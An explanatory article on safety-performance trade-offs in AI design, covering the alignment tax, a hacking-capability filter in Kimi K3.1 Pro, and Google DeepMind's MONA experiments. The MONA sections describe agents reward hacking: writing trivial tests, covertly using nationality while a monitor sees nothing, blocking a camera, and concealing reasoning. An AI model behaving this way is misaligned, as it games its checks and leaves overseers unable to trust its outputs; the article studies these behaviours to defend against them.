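# Safety-performance trade-offs in AI system design: what it costs to limit planning, actions, sensors, autonomy and training

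## What a safety-performance trade-off is and how its cost is measured

A safety-performance trade-off exists when making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer makes it worse at its task, and improving its performance makes it less safe. For example, a delivery drone with a low speed limit does less damage in a collision but delivers its parcels later. A lever is a design choice that developers can set to make a system safer, which may also make it less capable. The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance, time or money that developers lose by using the safer version of a system instead of the less safe one.

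Levers matter most for agents, AI systems that take a series of actions toward a goal, using software tools or a body. Five levers recur. Designers can shorten the planning horizon, the number of steps ahead that a system's training or run-time search takes into account. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans one room at a time has a shorter horizon than one that plans the week's cleaning for the whole house. Designers can also impose a constraint, a limit the system must obey however much reward it would gain by breaking it, such as a ban on flying a drone near an airport. They can keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve, correct or complete some of the system's actions. For example, an email assistant may write replies but leave its owner to send them. Designers can restrict the system's sensors and actuators, the channels through which it takes in information and acts, including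 web and software access. A shopping assistant without a payment card can compare prices but cannot buy anything. Finally, designers can train the system offline, on a fixed set of recorded data, rather than online, where it learns from fresh attempts. A driving system trained offline learns from recordings of human drivers and never tries out a manoeuvre on a road during training.

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a trained network, by which it chooses its next action. In reinforcement learning (RL), the agent tries actions, and training strengthens those that bring more reward. The score used in training is the measured reward, which can differ from the true objective, meaning what the developers want. Reward hacking is getting a high measured reward in a way the developers would reject. For example, a customer-service agent that earns reward for each complaint it closes can score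 well by closing complaints it has not resolved.

Suppose a company tests three warehouse robots. Robot A moves 100 boxes an hour and has four accidents a year, B moves 90 boxes and has one accident, and C moves 80 boxes and has two. Nobody has a reason to buy C, because B is both faster and safer. A and B make up what economists call the Pareto frontier, the set of designs from which a company can gain safety only by giving up performance, or gain performance only by giving up safety. Tightening a limit on the robot moves a company along the frontier, from A to B. Better engineering can move the frontier itself, for example with a new version of B that still has one accident a year but moves 98 boxes an hour.

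### Safety as a cost of development

The political scientist Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early attempt to state the problem in these terms. In *AI Governance* (2018), he asked researchers to find the "safety production function", which relates inputs to the amount of safety they produce. His inputs include computing power, money, talent and time for evaluation, as well as limits on the finished system's actuators, speed, generality or capability. These limits are levers in the sense used here.

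Dafoe cared about the slope of this function because of its political consequences. If safety costs little performance, and a small lead in performance brings little extra profit or power, ordinary institutions can probably cope. If the trade-off is steep and small leads are worth a great deal, governments may need far more drastic measures. He sorted the views he met among researchers into rough classes by cost:

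| Class | Cost of safety, as a share of development cost | Dafoe's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–10% | none given |
| Medium | 10–100% | building a reliable nuclear power plant |
| Hard or near impossible | over 100%, perhaps far over | a moon landing with no test launch beforehand |

The last entry on the list is "We don't know". The percentages are opinions rather than measurements, and they concern preventing very advanced systems from causing catastrophe, a much larger job than adding an approval button to an email assistant. Dafoe also let the unit be money, time or whatever fits best. The choice of unit matters because some safety work may be easy with two years to spare after the system exists and almost impossible without them, a difference that a budget in dollars would not show.

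Some trade-offs seem unavoidable in any design. Testing before release takes staff and computing time that could have gone into the next system. A modest amount of testing also helps capability, since developers learn how their system behaves, but past some point more testing improves only safety. An agent can also do less if it must wait until people understand its plans, or if it has no money or unfiltered internet access. These examples cannot prove that every safe design sacrifices some performance, but it is hard to describe a case in which developers face no such choice. Either the available checks would catch nothing, so the cautious course is not to release the system at all, giving up all of its benefits, or the developers are already certain that the system is safe, which is rare.

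If so, a safety proposal should be judged by the size of its trade-off, or "alignment tax", rather than rejected for having one. The term goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and spread through the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. At 0%, the safe system does everything the unsafe one does with the same resources. The tax is infinite if the unsafe system can carry out plans that the safe one cannot, even with more time, money and computing power. A proposal with an infinite tax may still be useful, because the limited system might be good enough to help researchers design a better one. Among finite taxes, lower is better because more people will accept a tax of 0.1% than one of 80%. Enforceability also matters. A limit that outsiders can check is easier to write into law, and an enforceable limit with a moderate tax may protect more people than one with a low tax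 that developers can secretly switch off.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a technical plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) use the term "safer design patterns" for design choices that help other safeguards work but do not make a system safe on their own. They ask developers to push the Pareto frontier outward, typically by improving the performance of a safe design, and to measure the trade-off in a setting as close to real use as possible, because a company often has to pick a single design in the end. An unsafe agent performs badly in any full sense of the word, so they use "performance" to mean only the specific quality, such as cost, speed or reasoning ability, that trades off against safety in a given case.

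### Why restrictions cost something, and when they are free

Simple mathematics gives a reason to expect safety restrictions to reduce performance. Let A be the set of all policies that the designers could use, and let R(a) be the measured reward of a policy a. A safety restriction rules out some policies and leaves a smaller set S. Since every policy in S is also in A, the best reward available in S cannot be higher than the best available in A.

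1. Let s\* be the policy in S with the highest measured reward, and a\* the policy in A with the highest measured reward.
2. Every policy in S is also in A, so s\* is in A.
3. No policy in A scores higher than a\*. Therefore R(s\*) ≤ R(a\*).

The cost of the restriction, R(a\*) − R(s\*), is never negative. It is zero exactly when S contains a policy that scores as high as a\*.

The argument also applies to restrictions other than outright bans. An agent with a microphone can always ignore it, so removing the microphone adds no new policies. A shorter planning horizon changes what training rewards, but any policy it produces was already available. The same is true of a policy learned from recordings. The argument only partly applies to human involvement. A veto removes actions, but a person who corrects the agent may supply knowledge that it lacked, and the two together can then outperform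 the agent alone.

The inequality gives the sign of the cost but not its size. It also applies only to the best achievable measured reward, and a lever can have no cost or even be beneficial in three situations.

**The reward is wrong.** Suppose a cleaning robot earns reward when its own camera detects no dust. Cleaning the floor properly scores 8 and is worth 8 to the owner, while covering the camera scores 10 and is worth nothing. A rule against covering the camera lowers the best measured reward from 10 to 8, as the inequality requires, but raises the value to the owner from 0 to 8. Much of the interest in limiting planning comes from the possibility of gains like this. If reward hacking takes longer or stronger optimisation to discover than doing the task properly, a weaker optimiser may never find it.

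The benefit depends on removing bad policies faster than good ones, and Shah and colleagues doubt that crude limits do this. They discuss "satisficers", which take the first action above some threshold of value, and "quantilizers", which choose at random among the top few percent of actions. Both restrict good planning along with bad, and the researchers expect them to lose too much performance to be worthwhile. They are more hopeful about training that does not reward outcomes beyond a short horizon and adds a trusted overseer's judgement of whether each step looks sensible. But a naive version of this approach could produce agents that cannot plan ahead at all.

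**The system's model of the world is wrong.** The policy a system rates highest may not be the best one. Suppose a navigation program correctly estimates 30 minutes for the usual road and predicts 20 for an untried track that actually takes 45. Restricting it to known roads gets the driver there 15 minutes earlier. A system that picks the option with the highest predicted reward tends to pick options whose rewards it has overestimated, so these errors do not cancel out. The more untested options it may consider, the more chances there are for this error. The inequality still holds, since the true best route is at least as good as any restricted one, but the program would not have chosen it. One family of remedies trains an agent as if an adversary would choose the situation in which it has the most room to improve. According to Shah and colleagues, this discourages overconfidence and may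 help in unfamiliar situations, though in its purest form it also reduces performance considerably.

**The constraint does not bind.** A constraint binds when it rules out the action the system would otherwise take. Economists use "shadow price" for the reward gained by loosening such a constraint by one unit. If the action is already allowed, the constraint does not reduce performance. Specialised agents can often be limited in this way. Shah and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could work with read-only internet access and a short list of sites to which it may write. A human programmer would find those limits unbearable because their tasks are more varied.

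How much a safety constraint reduces performance can change over time, so a small performance loss measured on this year's agent is weak evidence about the loss on the next one. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer perform better, and their reasoning is easier to check. As long as the best models work this way, requiring them to reason in readable text reduces performance little. The loss would grow if some unreadable form of reasoning became much more effective, a possibility that Shah and colleagues take seriously. They expect a similar change for human oversight. Unreliable agents need a person to check on them anyway, so a safety rule that requires checks adds little. Once an agent seldom makes mistakes, its users may prefer to leave it alone, and the same rule becomes a nuisance.

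The value of full autonomy is disputed. Shah and colleagues argue that limiting agents to well-defined tasks and resources would sacrifice fairly little, because work such as finding cures for diseases requires expertise far more than independence. They concede that frequent questions from agents tire users. Their argument is weakest where the value comes from speed, as in trading or defence against cyberattacks.

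### Units of cost and fair comparisons

Performance loss is most often measured in benchmark points. Researchers run a system with and without the safety restriction on the same test tasks and subtract one success rate from the other. The result is easy to publish, but the same drop can mean different things. A fall from 99% to 98% doubles the number of failures, while a fall from 51% to 50% raises it by only about 2%. An average can also hide which tasks are affected. A two-point drop may mean slightly worse results on every kind of task, or complete failure on one kind that makes up 2% of the test.

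Extra compute is the additional computing that the safer, restricted agent needs to reach the same result as the unrestricted one. If the unrestricted agent solves a problem with 10 hours of computing and the restricted agent needs 12, the extra compute is 20%. If the restricted agent never solves the problem, the extra compute is infinite, even if both agents score the same on an easier test.

Delay is the time spent waiting for a person's approval or for tests to finish before a release. If an agent works for ten minutes and then waits two hours for a signature, the task takes two hours longer, but the agent's score and compute use stay the same. For systems that refuse dangerous requests, a natural measure is the share of harmless tasks they refuse by mistake.

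These units cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A hospital may accept a day's delay for a more careful diagnosis, while the same delay makes a fraud detector useless. Reducing the performance lost to a safety measure, in any unit, also does not necessarily make the world safer, because developers may respond by taking more risk elsewhere. Economists call this risk compensation.

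A fair comparison changes only the safety limit being tested. Both versions need the same starting model, amount of training, tools, time limit and number of attempts per task. They also need equally careful tuning, because a well-tuned standard system will beat a poorly tuned safe one for reasons unrelated to safety. If the safe version has filters that refuse requests, researchers must decide whether to measure the model's underlying ability or how the product performs with its filters on. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared the Chinese model Kimi K3 with American models on a test of writing software exploits. It turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, and it reported 95% confidence intervals. Without some such measure of chance variation, researchers can't tell whether a gap of two or three points is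 noise.

### A worked example: the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to that Chinese model, is an unusually clear example. The Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced it in October 2026 as an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. A developer cannot recall such a model or update its safeguards once copies have spread, so Moonshot tried to weaken its hacking ability before release. This method doesn't fit neatly under any one of the five headings, because it limits what the model can do by changing what it learns from.

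*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot tried to limit the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. During development, the company saw this skill rise steadily as training grew, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the RL exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. To measure the effect, Moonshot used an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must get the program to run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material and tasks left in solved 90.5% of the test tasks within three attempts, while the released model solved 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking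 skills* (Constantin, 2026).

From these three numbers one can calculate several different "costs":

| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many points did the removal take off? | 90.5 − 81.0 | 9.5 points |
| What share of solved tasks did it take away? | 9.5 ÷ 90.5 | about a tenth |
| What share of the gain over K3 did it take away? | 9.5 ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) | about a sixth |
| How did the failure rate change? | from 9.5% to 19.0% | it doubled |
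| How does the released model compare with K3? | 81.0 − 33.3 | 47.7 points higher |

All five answers are correct, and a company could make its filter look strong or weak by choosing among them. Only the comparison with the unfiltered version isolates the filter's effect. The gap between K3 and its successor also reflects everything else that changed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. The share of the gain is still useful, because it shows that the filter held back a sixth of the hacking skill that came with this extra training.

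The 9.5-point gap depends on how many attempts the test allows. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, success rates of 90.5% and 81.0% within three attempts would correspond to about 54% and 43% on a single attempt, a gap of about 12 points. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the true single-attempt gap may differ from 12 points, but there is no reason to expect it to be 9.5. It is also unclear how closely the two versions' training matched in other respects, since AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered one only as "similar".

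Whether the 9.5-point drop is a cost depends on what someone wants from the model. Moonshot intended to lower the hacking score, saying it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On its test, the removal moved Kimi from above DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%, to below it. The same drop is a loss for a security team that wants to find the holes in its own old software, work that Moonshot itself presents as a benefit of open models.

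The safety gained was modest in absolute terms. An attacker who downloads the model gets one that succeeds on four out of five tasks in a demanding test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in later tests the filtered model became the first open-weight model to match a leading closed model of June 2026 on three simulated networks built for attack exercises. Neither model completed the institute's hardest network. These results fit Moonshot's claim that its model trails the best closed ones by some months. They also mean that removing data slowed the spread of these skills but didn't prevent it.

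The alignment tax in the ordinary sense would be any loss of ability in harmless work. Shah and colleagues warned in 2025 that removing a dangerous capability might damage useful ones too much to be practical. The damage here cannot have been very large. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On Moonshot AI's own test of long coding projects, it scored 61.2% against 55.95% for K3. Neither result comes with a score for the unfiltered version, and the comparison of the two versions that Maier reports covers only exploits, so the loss in general coding ability could be zero or several points.

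## A coding agent trained to optimise one step at a time

Moonshot weakened its model's skill by removing the relevant training material. A designer can instead change which consequences of an action count during training, as Google DeepMind does in MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). MONA trains the agent to optimise one step at a time, so the reward for an action does not depend on anything that happens later. The foresight comes from an overseer, either a person or another program, who judges whether the action looks useful for the rest of the task. This judgement becomes part of the reward.

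The method comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) and targets multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy in which two or more steps together earn a high reward that none of them would earn alone. For example, a bookkeeping agent might switch off an audit on Monday and overstate the profits on Tuesday. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters a user to get a good rating.

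Multi-step reward hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones. There are more possible sequences of actions than single actions, an early step can undermine the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations that no person understands. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward. Farquhar and colleagues wanted a method that would also work on hacks nobody notices.

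### What each kind of training maximises

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment. For a chatbot, a step could be one turn of a conversation. Let sₜ be the state of the world at step t, aₜ the agent's action, r the reward and n the last step. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

| Training | What it maximises, on average, at step t | In words |
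|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | r(sₜ, aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + γⁿ⁻ᵗ r(sₙ, aₙ) | This step's reward plus all later rewards |
| Myopic RL | r(sₜ, aₜ) | This step's reward only |
| MONA | rᴵ(sₜ, aₜ) + rᴬ(sₜ, aₜ) | This step's reward plus the overseer's approval |

In the MONA objective, rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for the step, and rᴬ is the non-myopic approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

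Suppose the bookkeeping agent has three options on Monday, with the invented rewards below, and γ is 1.

| Monday's action | Monday's reward | Tuesday's reward | Approval | Ordinary RL | Myopic RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the audit | 0 | 10 | 0 | **10** | 0 | 0 |
| Enter invoices | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | **1** | 1 |
| Read the tax rules | 0 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | **3** |

Ordinary RL makes the agent more likely to sabotage the audit by switching it off. Myopic RL avoids this, but the agent also neglects to read the tax rules, which would help later but earns no reward that day. With MONA, the agent reads the rules and leaves the audit on, because the overseer can see why reading the rules would help and sees no reason to switch off an audit.

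Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what each agent has an incentive to control. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive over something if controlling it directly could raise the agent's score. To find these incentives, one draws an arrow from each event to whatever it influences. An agent has a control incentive over an event if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that event, to a reward that counts in training. In the theorem, sₜ is the state that the action at step t produces.

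- An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every state sₜ, …, sₙ and every reward rₜ, …, rₙ.
- A MONA agent has one over sₜ, rᴵₜ and rᴬₜ, but over no later state or reward.

The proof starts from the fact that an action changes the next state, which changes the one after it, and so on to the end, and that each state affects a reward. Ordinary RL counts all these rewards, so every state can affect a reward that counts. MONA counts only the rewards of the current step, which later states cannot affect.

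The theorem concerns incentives, so it does not guarantee good behaviour. A MONA agent might still switch off the audit out of a habit it had before training, but Tuesday's profits would not reinforce that habit during training. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval, for instance by making a bad action look sensible. Developers must address this single-step reward hacking by other means.

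If the approval for an action equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after it, perfect MONA training produces an agent that collects at least as much reward as the expert from any state. This is because the agent chooses the best action on the assumption that the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert is already optimal, so is the agent. Perfect imitation could only match the expert. How much reward MONA gives up therefore depends heavily on the overseer's foresight.

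### Writing tests and then the program

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, as the agent. Each task had two steps. The agent first read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. It then wrote the program and was rewarded for the share of those tests the program passed. The set-up imitates work that developers cannot fully check themselves, so they rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. A separate copy of the model, which did not change during training, graded the tests from 0 to 1. It was instructed to give points for valid inputs and correct outputs, but not for covering the whole problem.

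Google had already trained Gemini heavily on problems like these, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this instruction affected its learning in subtle ways. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. They ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which set chance factors such as the order of the data.

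Both agents were making fewer mistakes after 300 to 400 training steps. By about 500, the ordinary agent was cheating. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged and passed every test. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on a cruder method, repeating one test ten times and writing a program that always returned the same value.

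Cheating could raise the agent's total reward because the score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. An agent trained on both steps together could lose some or all of the test score, at most about 0.1, and still gain overall if easy tests raised the program's score by more. The researchers also deducted 0.002 for each character of the program. Returning the list unsorted saves eight characters, or 0.016, which is enough to decide which of two programs scores higher when both pass every test. Under MONA, the program's score doesn't affect how the agent is trained to write tests, so making them easy brings no advantage.

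The ordinary agent ended with a higher measured reward, but the MONA agent did much better on separate high-quality tests that neither agent had written. The restricted-set argument predicts the lower measured reward, and the MONA agent's better programs fall under the exception for cases where the reward is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues plot both gaps as training curves but don't quantify them.

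It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. An easy test is still correct, so a grader that scored only correctness would give it full marks. Filan raised this problem with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, in *43* (2025), an episode of the podcast AXRP. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests somewhat, though it was not instructed to, and that this was probably the main reason the agent wrote good ones. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner considers the grader a fair stand-in for a person who cannot judge tests perfectly but would find ten identical ones odd.

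The ordinary agent cheated despite having the same grader, so the shorter horizon made a difference. The experiment does not show that a short horizon would be enough to prevent cheating if the overseer truly had no preference between good and bad preparation.

MONA also leaves a simpler cheat possible, in which the agent writes a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This cheat takes only one step. It sometimes happened in the experiments, more often under ordinary RL than under MONA. The deduction for long programs helped to prevent it, since listing special cases makes a program much longer.

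### Loan decisions without nationality

The loan experiment used invented applicants, and its designers arranged the data so that the agent would be more accurate if it broke a rule against using nationality. They labelled applicants "accept" if their income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then made every applicant with an "accept" label Welsh and every other applicant English. As a result, comparing income with expenses predicted the label 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

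The agent, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each application and then decided from the summary alone. A monitor, another copy of the model, penalised summaries that referred to nationality. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that relies on cash flow can average 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that uses nationality can average 1.

Farquhar and colleagues trained five agents with each method. Under both methods the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 out of a possible 1, so anyone relying on the monitor would have concluded that all the agents obeyed the rule. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, the best possible without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored higher, which was possible only if they used it. To confirm this, the researchers swapped only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' reward fell sharply, while the MONA agents'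 reward hardly changed.

Using nationality could add up to 0.6 to an agent's average. Anyone who follows the rule against using it would forgo that gain, including a scrupulous human loan officer. MONA seems to have caused no further loss, but the task was easy for it. Each application contained only a handful of relevant facts and the summary had no length limit, so the agent could repeat nearly all of them. Lindner told Filan that he would expect some loss with long applications and short summaries. This version of MONA didn't reward a summary for being useful to the later decision, though an overseer could add that to the approval.

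In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suspect that Gemini already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, an agent can conceal its reasoning even when nobody has penalised it for reasoning openly.

### A camera and two boxes

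The third experiment used Camera Dropbox, a simulated world of 16 squares in which an agent pushes two boxes around. The designers want the agent to push one of them into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then getting both boxes into the hole.

Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward, each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. Suppose the honest solution takes m steps and the hack takes k more steps.

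1. The honest solution earns 1 − 0.01m.
2. The hack earns 2 − 0.01(m + k).
3. The hack is ahead by 1 − 0.01k, which is positive whenever k is less than 100.

An episode has only 50 steps, so the hack earns more reward than the honest solution whenever the agent has time to finish it. With m = 10 and k = 15, for example, the honest solution earns 0.90 and the hack 1.75. The designers' scoring, which the agent never sees, gives 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the hack scores 0 even before the step penalties.

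Because the world is so small, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best behaviour for every horizon from 1 to 50 steps. They set the approval for each possible action to the expected reward of then following a policy that pushes in exactly one box. That policy would not take advantage of a blocked camera, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval. With a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted. As the horizon grew, it began to cheat from starting positions where the hack brought reward quickly, and with a long enough horizon it always cheated. The horizon at which cheating starts depends on how many steps separate the preparation of the hack from its reward.

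The researchers then added random errors to the approval, to imitate a less competent overseer. An agent with a very short horizon often failed the task, because it relied almost entirely on the faulty approval. A somewhat longer horizon compensated for the errors. Even when they were large, the agent did the job without cheating over a range of horizons, which Lindner recalled as something like 5 to 15 steps. Worse approval raises the bottom of this range, because the agent needs to look further ahead to do better than its overseer, while the number of steps needed for the hack stays the same. Requiring two or three boxes to block the camera made the hack harder and raised the top of the range.

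Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would need to guess cautiously. As Lindner acknowledged, random errors are fairly harmless because they seldom point consistently towards a hack. A systematically biased overseer could do more harm.

A longer horizon usually raises the reward, but there are exceptions. For example, an agent might choose between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100, the other with −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead compares 1 with −1, takes the first path and ends up with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. An agent that looks all three steps ahead takes the first path. Because of such cases, the researchers could not prove that each added step of horizon always increases the reward.

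The researchers also tested whether MONA only keeps agents from discovering hacks. They took an agent that always blocked the camera and trained it further with MONA. The agent stopped cheating and learned the intended behaviour, so MONA must also have changed which behaviour training reinforced.

### Approval based on results

An overseer who waits to see how an action turns out before approving it defeats the purpose of MONA. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by giving each summary to a fixed copy of the model, letting that copy decide on the loan, and using the reward for its decision as approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to decide by nationality. Training still optimised only one step at a time, but the approval now included the later reward, so a summary that covertly conveyed nationality earned more approval than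 an honest one.

The same problem appears in milder forms. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on results. In the safest, overseers ask whether an action would help them finish the task themselves, but this limits the agent to plans that its overseers could carry out. The researchers expect it will often be better for overseers to judge how useful an action would be to the agent, without seeing what the agent does next, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have made.

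Using a prediction market for the forecast, where traders bet on outcomes, is riskier. Traders in the loan task might spot the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why traders expected a high reward. In the extreme case, the overseer plays out the whole task in the real world and passes back the resulting rewards, which is ordinary RL.

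A practical system would probably need a program to supply much of the approval, since people are slow and expensive. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested this on the box-pushing task. Heath first checked the original contrast using the MONA team's released data, without repeating the full training, and then trained two simple classifiers on recorded behaviour. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

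| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% | about 1 million |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% | about 1 million |
| MONA with learned approval (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never cheated, but it seldom did anything useful. An agent that cannot push one box into a hole is unlikely to manage the longer hack, so the 0% cheating rate is weak evidence of safety. The 11.9% is equally weak evidence of a large performance loss, because this agent had less than a five-hundredth of the training. Heath also ran most settings only once. Much longer training with the same classifiers could make the agent competent and honest, or it could lead it to cheat.

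### What a one-step horizon gives up

MONA discourages strategies that the overseer cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the loss of excellent strategies with a move from the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who later considered it brilliant. A MONA agent would have had great difficulty learning such a move, because an overseer would not have foreseen its value. In Go the measured reward and the true objective are the same, so losing the move would have brought no safety benefit. In most real work the two can differ, so a high-scoring strategy that the overseer cannot understand could be either a real discovery or a way of exploiting the reward.

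Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that Move 37 was a good example. Lee took it seriously when he saw it, and commentators began to make sense of it fairly quickly, so a top player acting as overseer might have approved it. Filan thought some opening moves that later programs introduced were better examples, because they look wrong until someone plays out the next ten moves or so. He suggested training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur's judgement as approval, and measuring how far the program surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea and thought such a program might become significantly superhuman, though some exceptional moves would remain out of reach. He compared it to supervising research, where he often recognises that a student's proposal is excellent even though he would not have thought of it.

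MONA saves a little computation because it does not pass rewards back through a long series of steps, but Lindner thought that collecting the approval would probably cost more money than this saves. But approval can help an agent find good early steps sooner and so learn from fewer attempts.

Developers can reduce the loss by making each step longer. Lindner described an agent working for an hour before an overseer checks its approach, instead of working for a day before anyone evaluates the final result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. For a very capable agent, that step might be uncomfortably short. Chatbot training from human ratings is already close to MONA, since people usually rate one response at a time. MONA would make the biggest difference for agents that carry out long tasks.

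Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers should improve their monitoring first. They made an exception for safety properties so important that even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They also warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in full-horizon training, because the agent may learn to hide the bad behaviour instead of giving it up. Their advice depends on their judgement of how dangerous agents are, so it could change as agents become more capable.

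None of these experiments measures how much performance a commercial coding agent would lose under MONA. The programming problems were short, the model was instructed to start out badly, and nobody would normally train a coding agent this way. Lindner told Filan in June 2025 that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but that the agents available when the project began were too weak to learn from long tasks. He expected such tests to be much easier by the time they spoke. The team also tried an auction game in which it expected ordinary RL agents to collude and MONA agents to compete. The ordinary agents experimented with collusion but never settled into it, so the game couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

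### Whether a myopically trained model can still plan

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that training an agent on one step at a time does not stop it from thinking many steps ahead. If the overseer approves of actions that lead to good results, the agent can earn approval by planning ahead to find them. Farquhar and colleagues accept the point. Language models, for example, learn by predicting one small piece of text at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model that has acquired goals of its own might also pursue a hack that its training never rewarded, and MONA would not necessarily prevent this.

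The mathematics also supports Ngo's view that the horizon alone determines little. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the state that follows. Ordinary RL with the reward M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′, favours the same actions as myopic training on M. Any safety advantage of myopic training must therefore come from how people arrive at the approval values, and from the mistakes they make when they judge actions rather than results.

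Ngo's main example, which Filan put to Lindner, is an AI that writes a book one paragraph at a time. The overseer reads the opening and imagines how the book will continue. Suppose the AI is heading towards pro-AI propaganda, and the book the overseer imagines is persuasive, or at least likely to sell. The overseer then approves of the opening because of where it leads, and one-step training reinforces the start of a long manipulation.

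Lindner agreed that such a policy could get the highest possible score under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it, because the opening would have to look better than an honest one before the agent had gained anything from the later manipulation. Filan answered with an admittedly far-fetched story about an AI that makes chemicals and accidentally produces one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees being in a good mood and giving a high rating later, takes this as a good sign, and approves now. Each slightly stronger chemical then earns a little more approval, so the AI doesn't need to plan long-term.

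The disagreement depends on what overseers can foresee. An overseer has no reason to approve if they don't foresee the high rating, and will object if they also see what causes it. The danger is that an overseer correctly predicts an attractive result but misses the trick behind it. Lindner thought this would be rare in people who think a plan through step by step, though he conceded that a prediction market could produce it. Filan thought it could also happen when an AI proposes to set up a company or another program to pursue some target. The overseer can be confident that the target will be met without knowing how.

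## Go programs and reasoning models that search less

MONA changes what an agent learns to plan for. Designers can also leave training unchanged and limit how much the finished system plans when it runs. Board games are good for measuring how much such a limit reduces performance, because a game program's search is a separate component that developers can switch off.

### AlphaGo Zero with its search switched off

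AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind presented in 2017, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the search uses these outputs. It simulates many lines of play, each in three stages:

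1. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of Q + U until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. Q is the average evaluation from earlier simulations that used the move. U is a bonus that is larger for moves to which the network gives a high probability, and it shrinks as the program tries the move more often.
2. The network evaluates the new position.
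3. The program adds this evaluation to the average of every move on the path that led there.

During training, the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. By the end of a search, it has usually tried the good moves far more often than the bad ones, and at full strength it plays the move it has tried most.

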